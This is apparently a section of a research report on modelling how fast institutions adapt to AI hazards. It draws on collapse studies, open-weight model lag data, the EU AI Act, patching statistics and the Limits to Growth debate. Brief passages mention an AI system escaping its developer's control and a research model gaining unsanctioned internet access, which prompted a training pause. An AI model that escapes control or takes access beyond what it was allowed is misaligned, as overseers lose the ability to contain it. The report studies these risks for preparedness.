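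The levelling off is hard to interpret. If some states are more fragile than others, the fragile ones tend to end first, and the average risk among the survivors can stay flat even while each state's own risk keeps rising with age. This loss of fragile states cannot explain the initial rise in risk, because it only lowers the average.

Kemp (2024) explains in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* that the end dates of states mark coups, changes of dynasty and changes of political form, such as Rome's move from republic to empire, as well as collapses. The pattern also may not hold for modern states. *Cliophysics*, a study of political stability in Africa, describes some countries where the risk is high at first, then constant, and later rises again.

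A society's age is also a poor proxy for the number of shocks it has faced. A state may weaken during a peaceful century because inequality grows or its soil deteriorates. Kemp's co-author Tim Kohler argues in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other catastrophes are often only triggers, whose effect depends on a society's internal dynamics.

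*Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to measuring recovery from shocks. It uses tree rings to count how many trees Pueblo farmers in the American Southwest felled for building each year between about AD 500 and 1300, then measures how closely each year's departure from the trend resembled the previous year's. A closer resemblance means a slower recovery. If four-fifths of a disturbance remains after one year, 64 percent remains after two, compared with 4 percent if only a fifth remains after the first year.

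This resemblance increased before four of the five major transformations in the record, and the fluctuations grew larger. Such a run of increases would occur by chance less than once in 200 times. Severe dips in maize-growing conditions had occurred earlier in these periods without causing a transformation, which suggests that the societies had become more fragile. However, tree felling is only an indirect sign of social stability. The last transformation, when farmers left the region during a severe climatic downturn, also did not fit the pattern.

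The Pueblo results can be consistent with those of Riris and colleagues. A society might recover more and more slowly while it keeps its established way of life, then reorganise after a crisis and recover better from the next one. A model could represent this by letting capacity erode between crises and partly resetting it after each one. The modeller would have to justify the reset, because a society that collapses permanently cannot reorganise.

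### Applying the evidence to AI hazards

AI hazards may not recur in roughly the same form, as floods do. Kreibich and colleagues usually treated a difference of more than about 50 percent between two events as large. In the earlier worked example comparing adaptation equations, hazard pressure rises by 49 percent a year. If shocks grew in proportion to that pressure, two shocks just over a year apart would differ by as much as the floods and droughts that local defences could not handle differed from earlier ones. For fast-growing hazards, the failure of defences beyond known extremes is therefore more relevant than the falling losses from ordinary weather.

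Learning is harder still when the kind of hazard changes. Suppose an incident happens every year and awareness fades at a rate of 0.06 a year. Awareness eventually builds up to about 17 times what one incident adds if every lesson still applies the following year, but to only 1.9 times if half of the accumulated awareness applies to the next year's hazard. Losing that half each year has the same effect as raising the fade rate from 0.06 to 0.75.

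Some defences carry over to new kinds of shock better than others. A family password for detecting cloned voices gives no protection from AI-written malware, but offline backups help after almost any attack that destroys data. Kreibich and colleagues note that early warning and land-use planning can limit the damage when a levee fails, which gives some support for investing in general measures. A modeller could therefore track general and specialised defences as separate stocks, with high carry-over for the general ones and low carry-over for the specialised ones.

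Attackers search for the weakest defence, whereas a river does not, even though a levee can raise its water level. Floods are a closer parallel to AI failures in how protection encourages exposure. If an AI system works reliably for years, a bank may remove the staff and procedures that could replace it, so a rare failure does more damage. A model needs a separate variable for this reliance because better protection can increase it.

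The studies of early societies are least useful for setting a model's numbers, because the changes they describe were slow. The median downturn in the prehistoric data lasted 98 years, and states aged over about two centuries. In the invented example of an ageing state, the rising hazard rate increases the risk over the first 20 years only from 3.9 to 4.5 percent. A scenario in which AI exhausts society within a decade needs a much faster mechanism, such as staff resigning after repeated emergencies, and evidence of how quickly that happens.

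## Estimating how fast institutions are adapting to AI

Past hazards show how long institutions once took to respond. Evidence about AI can show how they are responding now, and by December 2026 there was enough of it to compare how long a society has before a dangerous capability spreads with how long it needs to prepare. Some of this evidence gives durations, which a model can use as delays. Some of it records a change between two dates, which can give a growth rate. Much of it only counts activity, such as bills introduced or flaws fixed, and does not show whether protection is keeping up.

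### The time available

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the most advanced AI models gaining a capability and that capability becoming widely available. During the buffer, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Software companies can look for flaws with a better model than criminals have, and health agencies can stockpile protective equipment.

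The buffer is temporary because the cost of reproducing a capability falls quickly once someone has achieved it. For example, attacking a power grid takes a fixed level of skill, so rules that cover only the most advanced models stop working once cheaper models reach that level. Toner compares this to a world in which the uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until inspectors have to watch everyone who owns a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that nuclear weapons were enormously costly to control even though there was a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium.

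Toner supports two ways of lengthening the buffer. Developers can delay the open release of new capabilities, and researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities earlier so that preparation starts sooner. (Slowing the frontier itself is the subject of pacing models.)

In a model, the buffer offsets part of the response lag. In the earlier delayed-response example, hazard pressure grew at 0.4 a year and society avoided overload if new capacity arrived within about 21 months. If the government ordered capacity in response to frontier models instead of harm already under way, a four-month buffer would extend that limit to about 25 months.

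The buffer applies only to misuse. An AI system can escape its developer's control before anyone else has a copy, and Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work against that danger. She also warns that a new technique could suddenly improve the hacking ability of models that people have already downloaded, which would leave no buffer.

### How far open models trail

Researchers usually measure the buffer by comparing closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open model's score at release and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched it. The research group Epoch AI collects its own similar comparisons in *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills in *How Far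 Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, based on METR's time horizons.

| Source of estimate | Capability | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
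| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | 3 months |

These figures come from different tests, so they do not form a trend. AISI does report that the gap between open and closed models narrowed on its own tests, from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. The gap on these tests still varies by task. The open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short exercises, but on simulated attacks against whole networks it matched one from almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer such simulations. It also says its setup probably underestimates open models slightly.

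Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4–6 months on those with public data but 8–10 months on private ones.

Raschka's data also show that the measured lag depends partly on how recently someone released an open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed since its release. The 64-day figure is a completed buffer, the time that one level of capability took to spread. Modellers should use completed buffers, but their average is biased downwards because it leaves out capabilities that no open model has matched yet. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and AISI cautions that its earlier results do not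 predict how soon open models will catch up with these two.

Most people may still be unable to run a downloadable model. According to Tom's Hardware, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. So the buffer may last only a few months against a well-funded criminal group, but up to a year against someone working alone at home. Renting access narrows that difference. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it compared and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model that performed worse.

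### How fast people and organisations take up AI

Researchers disagree about how quickly AI will come into widespread use once it is available. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to redesign their work around it. They cite a survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. A modeller who used the 40 percent figure to measure society's dependence on AI would overstate it by a factor of at least 11.

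The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a reply by Scott Alexander, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Alexander points to professionals such as doctors who began using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to change. He also argues that slow adoption elsewhere would matter less if AI first sped up AI research inside the companies that build it.

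Newer data offer some support to both sides. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with Meta's AI agent in six weeks. But the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) found that output per hour rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) cites three consultancies' reports that companies struggle to expand their use of agents because of governance and organisation rather than technology.

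People can evidently sign up for AI much faster than organisations can reorganise around it. For a model of AI hazards, this difference matters more than the average speed, because attackers can often act alone while defenders belong to organisations. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a related disagreement. The head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and used one to help defend itself, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic of open releases calls this overstated, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Shared defences work best where one organisation can update everyone's systems at once, as a browser company can, but a hospital has to test and install its own updates.

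### How long laws take

The European Union's AI Act is the best-documented legal response. The Act itself sets most of the dates below.

| Step | Date | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 0 |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
| Bans on certain uses apply | February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 51 |
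| Most rules for high-risk uses apply, as first enacted | August 2026 | 63 |
| Latest date for those rules in the Commission's 2025 proposal to postpone them | December 2027 | 79 |

The starting date is again a matter of judgement. The original proposal predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, but legislators added the duties for general-purpose models later, during the negotiations. Those duties began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission could fine companies for breaching them only a year after that. Even 32 months is more than four times the longest cyber lag that AISI or Epoch AI measured in 2026.

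The United States is at an earlier stage. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news site Transformer, describes three major proposals before Congress in early December 2026, none of them law:

- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause.

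Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. If open models lag closed models by four months, they would by then have caught up with closed models released as late as March 2028. A voluntary White House framework for reviewing frontier models has no such delay, but The Next Web reports that it does not cover open models so far.

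Dates like these can enter a model as response lags. These laws, like others that restrict AI itself, usually belong in the hazard equation, but the number of bills should not be a term in any equation.

### Responses inside AI companies

AI companies can act much faster than legislatures. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company's frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

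The 11 days are only the length of the pause, and the 35 seconds begin only after someone has noticed the problem and decided to act, so neither figure should be used as a response lag.

Some companies have also let outside evaluators in. Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the evaluators' reports but cannot veto them. A month later, OpenAI (2026) described agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These arrangements could help people discover hazards sooner. Because the number of evaluators only measures activity, a modeller could measure this effect by comparing how long evaluators and outsiders take to find similar problems.

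### Measuring capacity directly

The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, by Gandhi and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to measure how well a country could cope with AI hazards. Its suggested indicators include the share of systems with current security patches, the supply of cybersecurity staff and the size of medical stockpiles. When Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, they identified possible improvements, such as screening purchases of dangerous biological materials, but they found no cybersecurity index with enough detail to use and often could not get recent data.

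Many of the sources for these estimates were rankings of countries, which cannot give an adaptation rate because a country that stands still moves up when others get worse. Xavier (2026) explains in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that the OECD.AI Index combines policy actions with observable results, so a country's score could rise just because its government had announced a strategy.

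Simons and colleagues extended the framework to companies that deploy AI agents and applied it to Microsoft's public documents. A company can weaken and strengthen society's position at the same time. Putting agents into critical infrastructure makes more people vulnerable if the agents fail, while tools for monitoring the agents help customers notice a failure and recover. A model needs to record these two effects separately. Public documents show which tools a company offers, but not how many customers use them or whether they work.

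In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) wrote AI crisis scenarios involving biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and concentration of power, then judged whether particular government capabilities would be available in time in each. In the vast majority of cases, the government could not use the capability in time unless it had prepared beforehand. Existing institutions seemed better placed to handle biological and cyber crises than loss of control or concentration of power.

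The researchers rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and say their findings are tentative. They found that some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. An equation that adds capabilities together would be wrong for these scenarios, because one missing capability can defeat the whole response. If each of 12 capabilities had an independent 90 percent chance of being ready, the chance that all were ready would be only 28 percent.

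The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that measures to build resilience are uneven and largely untested. According to Simons and colleagues, the report attributes underinvestment partly to the benefits being spread so widely that no single organisation has enough incentive to pay for the measures.

### Software flaws

Cybersecurity has better data than any other area, because organisations record when they learn of a flaw and when they fix it. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the median time to patch was 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting and 107 days for other flaws. The data are from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years.

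If organisations patch at a constant rate, a median of 87 days means they fix (ln 2)/87, or 0.8 percent, of the remaining flaws each day. If the patches are available when an adaptation buffer begins, organisations would fix 40 percent of the flaws during a buffer of 64 days, like that for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 79 percent during one of six and a half months.

Organisations probably don't patch flaws at a constant rate. Verizon, the American telecoms company, studied more than 13,000 organisations for its 2026 report on data breaches. According to CyberScoop, the median time to patch flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities rose from 32 days to 43. At a constant rate with a half-life of 43 days, organisations would fix more than 99 percent of these flaws within a year, but Verizon found that they had fully fixed only 26 percent, down from 38 percent the year before.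 Some of the unfixed flaws may have been discovered recently. A more plausible model has two groups of organisations, one that patches within weeks and another that takes much longer or never patches.

Attackers often move faster than institutions can patch their systems. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the average time from the release of a patch to the first attack as 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and −7 days in 2025. A negative number means attacks typically begin before a patch is available. Faster patching cannot prevent those attacks, so a model also needs to include defences such as detection and backups.

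*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that organisations discovered 52 percent of intrusions themselves in 2025, up from 43 percent, but that intruders remained undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11. Whether detection appears to be improving therefore depends on which indicator a modeller uses. Kutscher does not regard 2025 as a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, so the figures are best treated as a baseline from before AI's main effect.

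That effect may be visible in 2026. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) describes Google data showing that monthly disclosures of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. An AI agent discovered one flaw that attackers began exploiting within four days of its disclosure. At the patching rate implied by Moody's data, organisations would have fixed 3 percent of the affected systems by then.

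The number of disclosures is, however, a poor measure of the hazard. Attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, and more disclosures can mean that defenders are searching harder. A security researcher quoted in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) said in July that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

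Firefox shows what defenders can do with an adaptation buffer. Anthropic gave Mozilla early access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of the two models behind the April jump in hacking ability. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla's engineers credit both better models and their own improved methods of using them. The blogger jyn describes Project Glasswing and Daybreak as wider efforts to find and fix flaws before open models could exploit them.

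A fix can also help attackers, because it reveals where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM 5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes in its code but had not yet sent them to users. For such flaws, the time attackers have is the gap between when a fix is published and when users install it.

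### From counts to rates

The 423 fixes only measure activity, because nobody knows how many flaws remain in Firefox. A count of fixes becomes more useful when the size of the problem is known for the same period. Security Point Break (2026) reports both for the organisations in Verizon's study. They fixed 63.7 million instances of flaws in 2025, about 30 percent more than in 2024, while the total number of instances rose by 78 percent, from 296 million to 527 million. A model can use the 30 percent as an adaptation rate and the 78 percent as the growth rate of the hazard.

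| Evidence | Use in a model |
|---|---|
| Open-weight lag | Delay before misuse spreads |
| Dates of the EU AI Act | Response lag |
| Median patching time | Speed of one response in a given year |
| Growth in fixes and in flaws | Adaptation rate and hazard growth rate |
| Capacity assessments | Level of capacity, or a rate if repeated in the same way |
| Bills, evaluators, Firefox fixes | None without evidence of their effect |

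With Verizon's figures, the ratio of flaws to fixes grows by 37 percent a year (1.78/1.30 = 1.37) and doubles in a little over two years. The break-even adaptation rate is 78 percent. It falls to about 67 percent if the hazard is the number of flaws that attackers exploit, which is on course to reach about 210 in 2026, based on Google's data, two-thirds more than in 2025. A 30 percent adaptation rate is less than half of either break-even rate.

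This estimate of the adaptation rate is uncertain because it rests on a single year's change, and some of the growth in recorded flaws may come from better scanning. It also predates the AI tools that let Mozilla do more than a year's work in a month. For 2026, 30 percent would be far too low if many organisations achieved even a small part of that improvement, but it could be too high if they found flaws faster without installing the fixes any faster. The estimate also applies only to software. Adaptation to job losses, for example, depends on workers' ability to change jobs, which patching statistics don't measure.

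## Testing whether the assumptions decide the outcome

An estimated adaptation rate, such as the 30 percent a year for fixing software flaws, has no effect on a forecast if the model's equations determine the result regardless. The same six steps can test for this in models that predict collapse and models that predict survival. The best example to demonstrate them on is the dispute over *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that used a computer model to warn of global collapse, because critics changed the model's equations and its defenders replied in detail.

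### The six steps

1. List every feedback and mark it reinforcing or balancing. To classify a loop, count the links in which more of one thing leads to less of the next. An even number makes the loop reinforcing, and an odd number makes it balancing. If cyberattacks drive away security staff and having more staff reduces attacks, there are two such links, so the loop is reinforcing. A model fails this step if all its loops are of one kind, or if the only balancing loops work through the harm itself, as when an epidemic ends because nobody is left to infect.

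2. Ask whether protective capacity can rise at all. Find the stock that represents it and look for an inflow. The model fails if there is none, or if capacity can rise only once while the hazard keeps growing.

3. Find the break-even adaptation rate and compare it with the historical range. A modeller can do this by trying the middle of a range, keeping the half in which the outcome switches, and repeating. Ten reruns narrow a range of 0 to 100 percent to a tenth of a percentage point. If no rate changes the outcome, the equations have settled it. If the break-even rate lies inside the historical range, the outcome depends on which past case the modeller prefers. A break-even rate of 5 percent would have this problem, since the ozone treaty alone supports rates from 0.9 to 11.5 percent.

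4. Replace each functional form in turn. Rerunning a model with a different form or feedback, and not only with different parameters, is a structural test. Each replacement should fit the same early data as the original, so that any change in the outcome comes from the form. The model fails if the outcome switches between forms that the data cannot tell apart. A model with six equations and two alternatives for each needs 12 reruns, plus 60 more to change the equations two at a time.

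5. Run the model on a past period whose outcome is known. It fails if it produces a collapse that never happened or misses one that did. The period should include a turning point, because many forms can fit steady growth. The tests should also include societies that collapsed, since a model in which collapse is impossible would pass every test on survivors.

6. Report which conclusions survive, and state the assumption on which each of the others depends. A modeller fails this step by calling a result robust because it appeared in thousands of runs that all used the same equations.

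### Why changing the parameters is not enough

In the earlier worked example, protective capacity grew by a fixed amount each year while the hazard grew exponentially, so the hazard eventually overtook capacity whatever the parameters. A modeller could rerun that model with 10,000 combinations of growth rates and yearly gains and truthfully report overload in every run, but only because the equations guarantee that result.

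If a model assumed that governments instantly build twice the capacity they need, society would survive in every run, but that result would be equally uninformative because the assumption guarantees it. Varying parameters is still useful for finding out how soon something happens, or which measurements matter most. But every run uses the same equations, so agreement between runs is not evidence for those equations.

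### How World3 produces a collapse

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led by Dennis Meadows, wrote *The Limits to Growth* for the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, business people and officials. The book's model, World3, extended World2, a simpler model by Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer who pioneered system dynamics. World3 divides the world into five sectors: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution.

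*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) identifies two reinforcing loops that drive growth in its model. A larger population has more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later. More investment creates more industrial capital, which produces more output to invest. The limits on this growth are a maximum area of farmland, a stock of resources that can only shrink, and pollution that harms health and harvests.

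In the "standard run", which continues historical patterns without major policy changes, scarce resources eventually make capital shrink instead of grow. Suppose an economy invests 10 units a year and 7 units of its machinery wear out, so its capital grows by 3. As the best mines run out, extraction takes more machinery. If this diverts 4 of the 10 units, the remaining 6 cannot replace the 7 that wear out. Capital then shrinks, which reduces output and leaves even less to invest. Food production and medical services decline, and more people die.

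Delays in World3 make the collapse worse. Under the model's original settings, pollution takes 20 years to have its effect, and people take about as long to notice a change in life expectancy. Population and pollution therefore keep rising after industry has peaked. *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976) describes the result as overshoot and collapse, with growth ending well before 2100.

The MIT team regarded exponential growth followed by collapse as a robust pattern. *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus, 1992) quotes the team's claim that this pattern had appeared under every assumption tested up to then. In a 1992 sequel, the team reported that collapse was by far the most frequent outcome in thousands of runs.

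Many of those runs changed quantities such as the initial stock of resources. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (Warm, 2026) reports that doubling this stock in the 1972 book's model moved the peak of industrial output only from about 2010 to 2025. If resource use doubles every 15 years, a doubled stock lasts only about 15 years longer. With the doubled stock, pollution causes the collapse instead of scarcity.

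### Where World3 lets society adapt

World3 has several balancing loops, but some of them work through harm. For example, hunger raises the death rate, which reduces the population and its need for food. This loop ends growth without protecting anyone. In the first step, a modeller therefore has to separate such loops from those in which people act to reduce a danger, because counting them all together would not reveal a problem.

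Researchers at the University of Sussex argued in *Models of Doom* (1973) that World3 had too few balancing loops. MacNeil (2025), in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*, quotes their objection that the model left out "purposeful adaptive processes" in politics, society, the economy and technology. Jedlička makes a similar criticism of recent AI scenarios. Marie Jahoda, who chaired the Sussex project, thought that action on urgent problems might be the strongest balancing loop, and worried that a forecast of doom would discourage such action. She also worried that her group's criticism might make people complacent.

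The Sussex objection was partly right. In a later account that MacNeil quotes, the MIT modellers say the 1972 model already included health care, birth control, better farming, and the discovery and substitution of resources. They left recycling, pollution control and several other technologies for users to switch on in a chosen year, because they did not consider these proven and readily available worldwide. Once switched on, the whole improvement arrived in one step.

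A one-time cut in pollution per unit of output cannot offset continuing growth indefinitely. If output grows by 3.5 percent a year, it doubles every 20 years, so cutting pollution per unit by three-quarters keeps total pollution below its old level for only 40 years. If cleaner technology instead cut pollution per unit by 4 percent every year, total pollution would fall for as long as both trends lasted. World3 therefore gets a mixed result in the second step, because protective capacity can rise but an important part of it cannot keep rising.

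The MIT team did test better technology. Hecox reports that the model still showed collapse before 2100 under the team's most optimistic estimates. From this, the team concluded that faith in technology was dangerous because it distracted people from the problem of growth. Nordhaus replies that such runs could not test the conclusion because none of them removed the conditions that caused the decline.

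### A break-even rate for technology

Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, had been criticising these models since 1973, when his paper called Forrester's approach "measurement without data". Bardi, who wrote a history of the debate, notes that the paper was aimed at World2 but that its criticism also covered *The Limits to Growth*. MacNeil quotes Nordhaus as complaining that an inaccurate model gives only "a spurious and misleading precision". In 1992 Nordhaus added that the MIT team had not tried to estimate its equations for people's behaviour statistically.

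Economists also objected that World3 had no price response. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it and look for substitutes. Adding this balancing loop to the model is a structural test. Nordhaus explored the possible effects of substitution and technology with a model small enough to solve by hand.

In this model, output depends on labour, capital, land, natural resources and the level of technology. The amount of land is fixed, population grows at a rate n, and the economy uses up a fraction μ of the remaining resources each year. If technology improves at a rate h, income per person grows at

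g = 1.25h − 0.25n − 0.125μ

The term with n is negative because more people share the same land, and the term with μ is negative because resources run down. Nordhaus sets n at 1 percent a year and μ at 0.5 percent. With these values and no technological progress, income per person falls by about 0.3 percent a year.

Doubling the initial stock of resources makes income 9 percent higher at every date, but income still falls at the same rate. After about 28 years, it has fallen to the level where it would have started without the doubling. A modeller who tried larger stocks would find decline every time, because the size of the stock does not appear in the equation for growth.

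Adding technological progress reverses the outcome. Setting g to zero gives a break-even rate of 0.25 percent a year, so income in this model declines only if technology improves more slowly than that. Nordhaus puts the historical rate in developed countries at 1 to 2 percent, at least four times as high.

The low break-even rate also depends on a functional form. Nordhaus used the Cobb–Douglas form, in which more of the other inputs can always make up for using fewer natural resources. Resources earn a constant 10 percent of income, so if their use halves while output stays the same, their price doubles. Suppose instead that resources are what Nordhaus calls essential, meaning that every unit of output requires some minimum amount of them, however much machinery and labour are available. The shrinking supply of resources then eventually limits output, and the long-run growth of income per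 person becomes h − μ − n.

| Technological progress per year | Long-run growth of income per person, resources replaceable | Long-run growth of income per person, resources essential |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3% | −1.5% |
| 1% | +0.9% | −0.5% |
| 2% | +2.2% | +0.5% |

With essential resources, the break-even rate is 1.5 percent, in the middle of the historical range. The fourth step shows that the reassuring result of the third depends on how easily people can replace natural resources, which a modeller who used only the Cobb–Douglas form would not see. Technology that specifically saves resources could lower the break-even rate again.

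Nordhaus accepts that theory cannot settle the matter, because prices can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it. He writes that critics would be wrong to call the pessimistic scenario impossible. He also reports that a related measure, American labour productivity, grew by 2.9 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 but only 0.9 percent from 1973 to 1989. Future rates may fall outside the range seen in the past.

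### Exponential technology and the modellers' reply

Other critics changed the original models. In 1972 Robert Boyd added technology to World2 as a quantity that could grow, and the simulated collapse disappeared. The Sussex group let resources and pollution control in World3 improve steadily instead of in single steps. According to MacNeil, the group found that this postponed the catastrophes indefinitely, and that continuing progress in farming moved the limits on food production beyond the period the model covered.

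The MIT team replied that adding "exponential technologies" unsurprisingly made exponential growth possible. It objected that the Sussex group treated technology as free and purely beneficial, when in practice new technology arrives late and irregularly and can do harm. This is a good reply, because if output grows by 3.5 percent a year and pollution control improves by 4 percent, pollution can never overwhelm society in the model. The Sussex version also fails the fourth step, since its equation for technology guarantees survival if progress is fast enough.

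The MIT team's reply shows that technology has costs and delays, but not that they are large enough to cause the collapse in the team's original result. To settle that, a modeller would need to know how quickly each technology has improved, what the improvement cost, and whether the cost rises once the easy improvements have been made.

The modellers later moved some way towards their critics' position by including technology that adapts over time in the 2004 version of World3. Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, explains that that version's "comprehensive technology" scenario assumes progress of 4 percent a year, which she considers highly optimistic by historical standards. In this scenario, pollution emissions fall by 10 percent between 2000 and 2020, and by 48 percent by 2040. The rising cost of technology still eventually causes a decline, but no longer a collapse.

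Progress of 4 percent a year fails to prevent decline in World3, while 0.25 percent is enough in Nordhaus's smaller model. The World3 figure is the rate of improvement in particular technologies that cost money to develop and use, while Nordhaus's is the growth of productivity across the whole economy. The rate needed to prevent decline therefore applies only to the model that produced it, and a modeller can compare it only with historical rates for the same quantity.

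Herrington also answers an economist who had predicted that scarcity would increase public demand for taxes on scarce resources. She replies that taxes still do not fully reflect the cost of pollution or depletion, and that fossil fuel subsidies amount to 6.5 percent of world output. Prices may still have an effect, but governments can evidently weaken the response to them, and a modeller who adds a price response should allow for that.

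### Running World3 on the past

The MIT team checked World3 against the years 1900 to 1970, and the model's main variables followed the historical record. This was a weak test because the team already knew what had happened in those years, and the record contained no collapse in those variables for the model to reproduce.

A harder test would start the model in 1800 or earlier and check whether it produces a collapse that never happened. If it did, the equations might be leaving out some of the ways earlier societies overcame their limits. But wrong starting values could also produce a false collapse, and nobody has good figures for the world's capital and resources that far back.

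Herrington compared four scenarios from the 2004 version with data on ten variables, such as population, food and pollution. She counted how often each scenario was closest to the data, including ties.

| Scenario | What happens later | Variables for which it was among the closest |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Collapse as resources run out | 4 |
| Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
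| Comprehensive technology | Moderate decline | 7 |
| Stabilised world, with new social priorities | No collapse | 3 |

For two variables, no scenario met Herrington's standard. She considers the overall fit a credit to the modellers, and it does support their description of how the world grew. But it doesn't show how growth ends, because the two best-fitting scenarios, which end very differently, were still almost the same in 2020, and the data went no further than that year. Herrington therefore leaves open whether the coming decline will be a collapse.

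Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) found signs of adaptation in an earlier comparison, *Understanding Global Systems Today*, which fitted World3 to data for 1995 to 2012. According to Herrington, their results indicated that society had invested more in pollution control, food productivity and services than World3's doubled-resources scenario assumed. They also noted that poor data make some of the model's key quantities hard to check.

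Nebel and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to improve the parameters. They selected 35 and used a computer program that varied each in turn, kept the value that best matched eight data sets, and repeated the process. This reduced the total error by 18 percent. The model still produced a collapse between 2024 and 2030, and it did so again when they started the search from different resource estimates or weighted the data sets differently.

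This was a large test of the model's parameters but not of its structure, because the equations stayed the same. Nebel and colleagues acknowledge that World3 keeps the relationships between its variables constant, whereas societies would probably reorganise during a collapse. They therefore advise against drawing conclusions from the curves after the turning point.

The best fit set the labour force participation fraction at 1.02, meaning that 102 percent of the people who could work were in the labour force. It also lengthened the delay before pollution takes effect from 20 years to 116. Impossible or surprising values can mean that a parameter is compensating for something missing from the model, but they can also result from poor data. For pollution, Nebel and colleagues had to use carbon dioxide as a proxy for all pollutants.

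Warm compared the recalibrated model with later events. The model's graph implied a large slump in industrial output by 2025, which did not occur. Warm suspected that the pandemic had distorted the data, and raised the initial stock of energy resources from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion tonnes to match world vehicle production. This moved the peak to about the present.

The higher figure may be closer to the truth, but raising it after a missed forecast does not test the equations. Warm found that three different resource values remained plausible, and that vehicle production over the next few years would help decide between them. It would be a better test to state in advance which observations would count against the model. Nebel and colleagues had warned against relying on the exact timing, and their range for the collapse runs until 2030. The absence of the predicted slump is therefore evidence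 against the recalibrated curve, but not yet against every version of World3.

### Which conclusions survive

The last step is to separate the conclusions that hold across the different versions from those that depend on one assumption.

| Conclusion | Result of the tests |
|---|---|
| A larger stock of resources only delays scarcity if use keeps growing | Holds in World3 |
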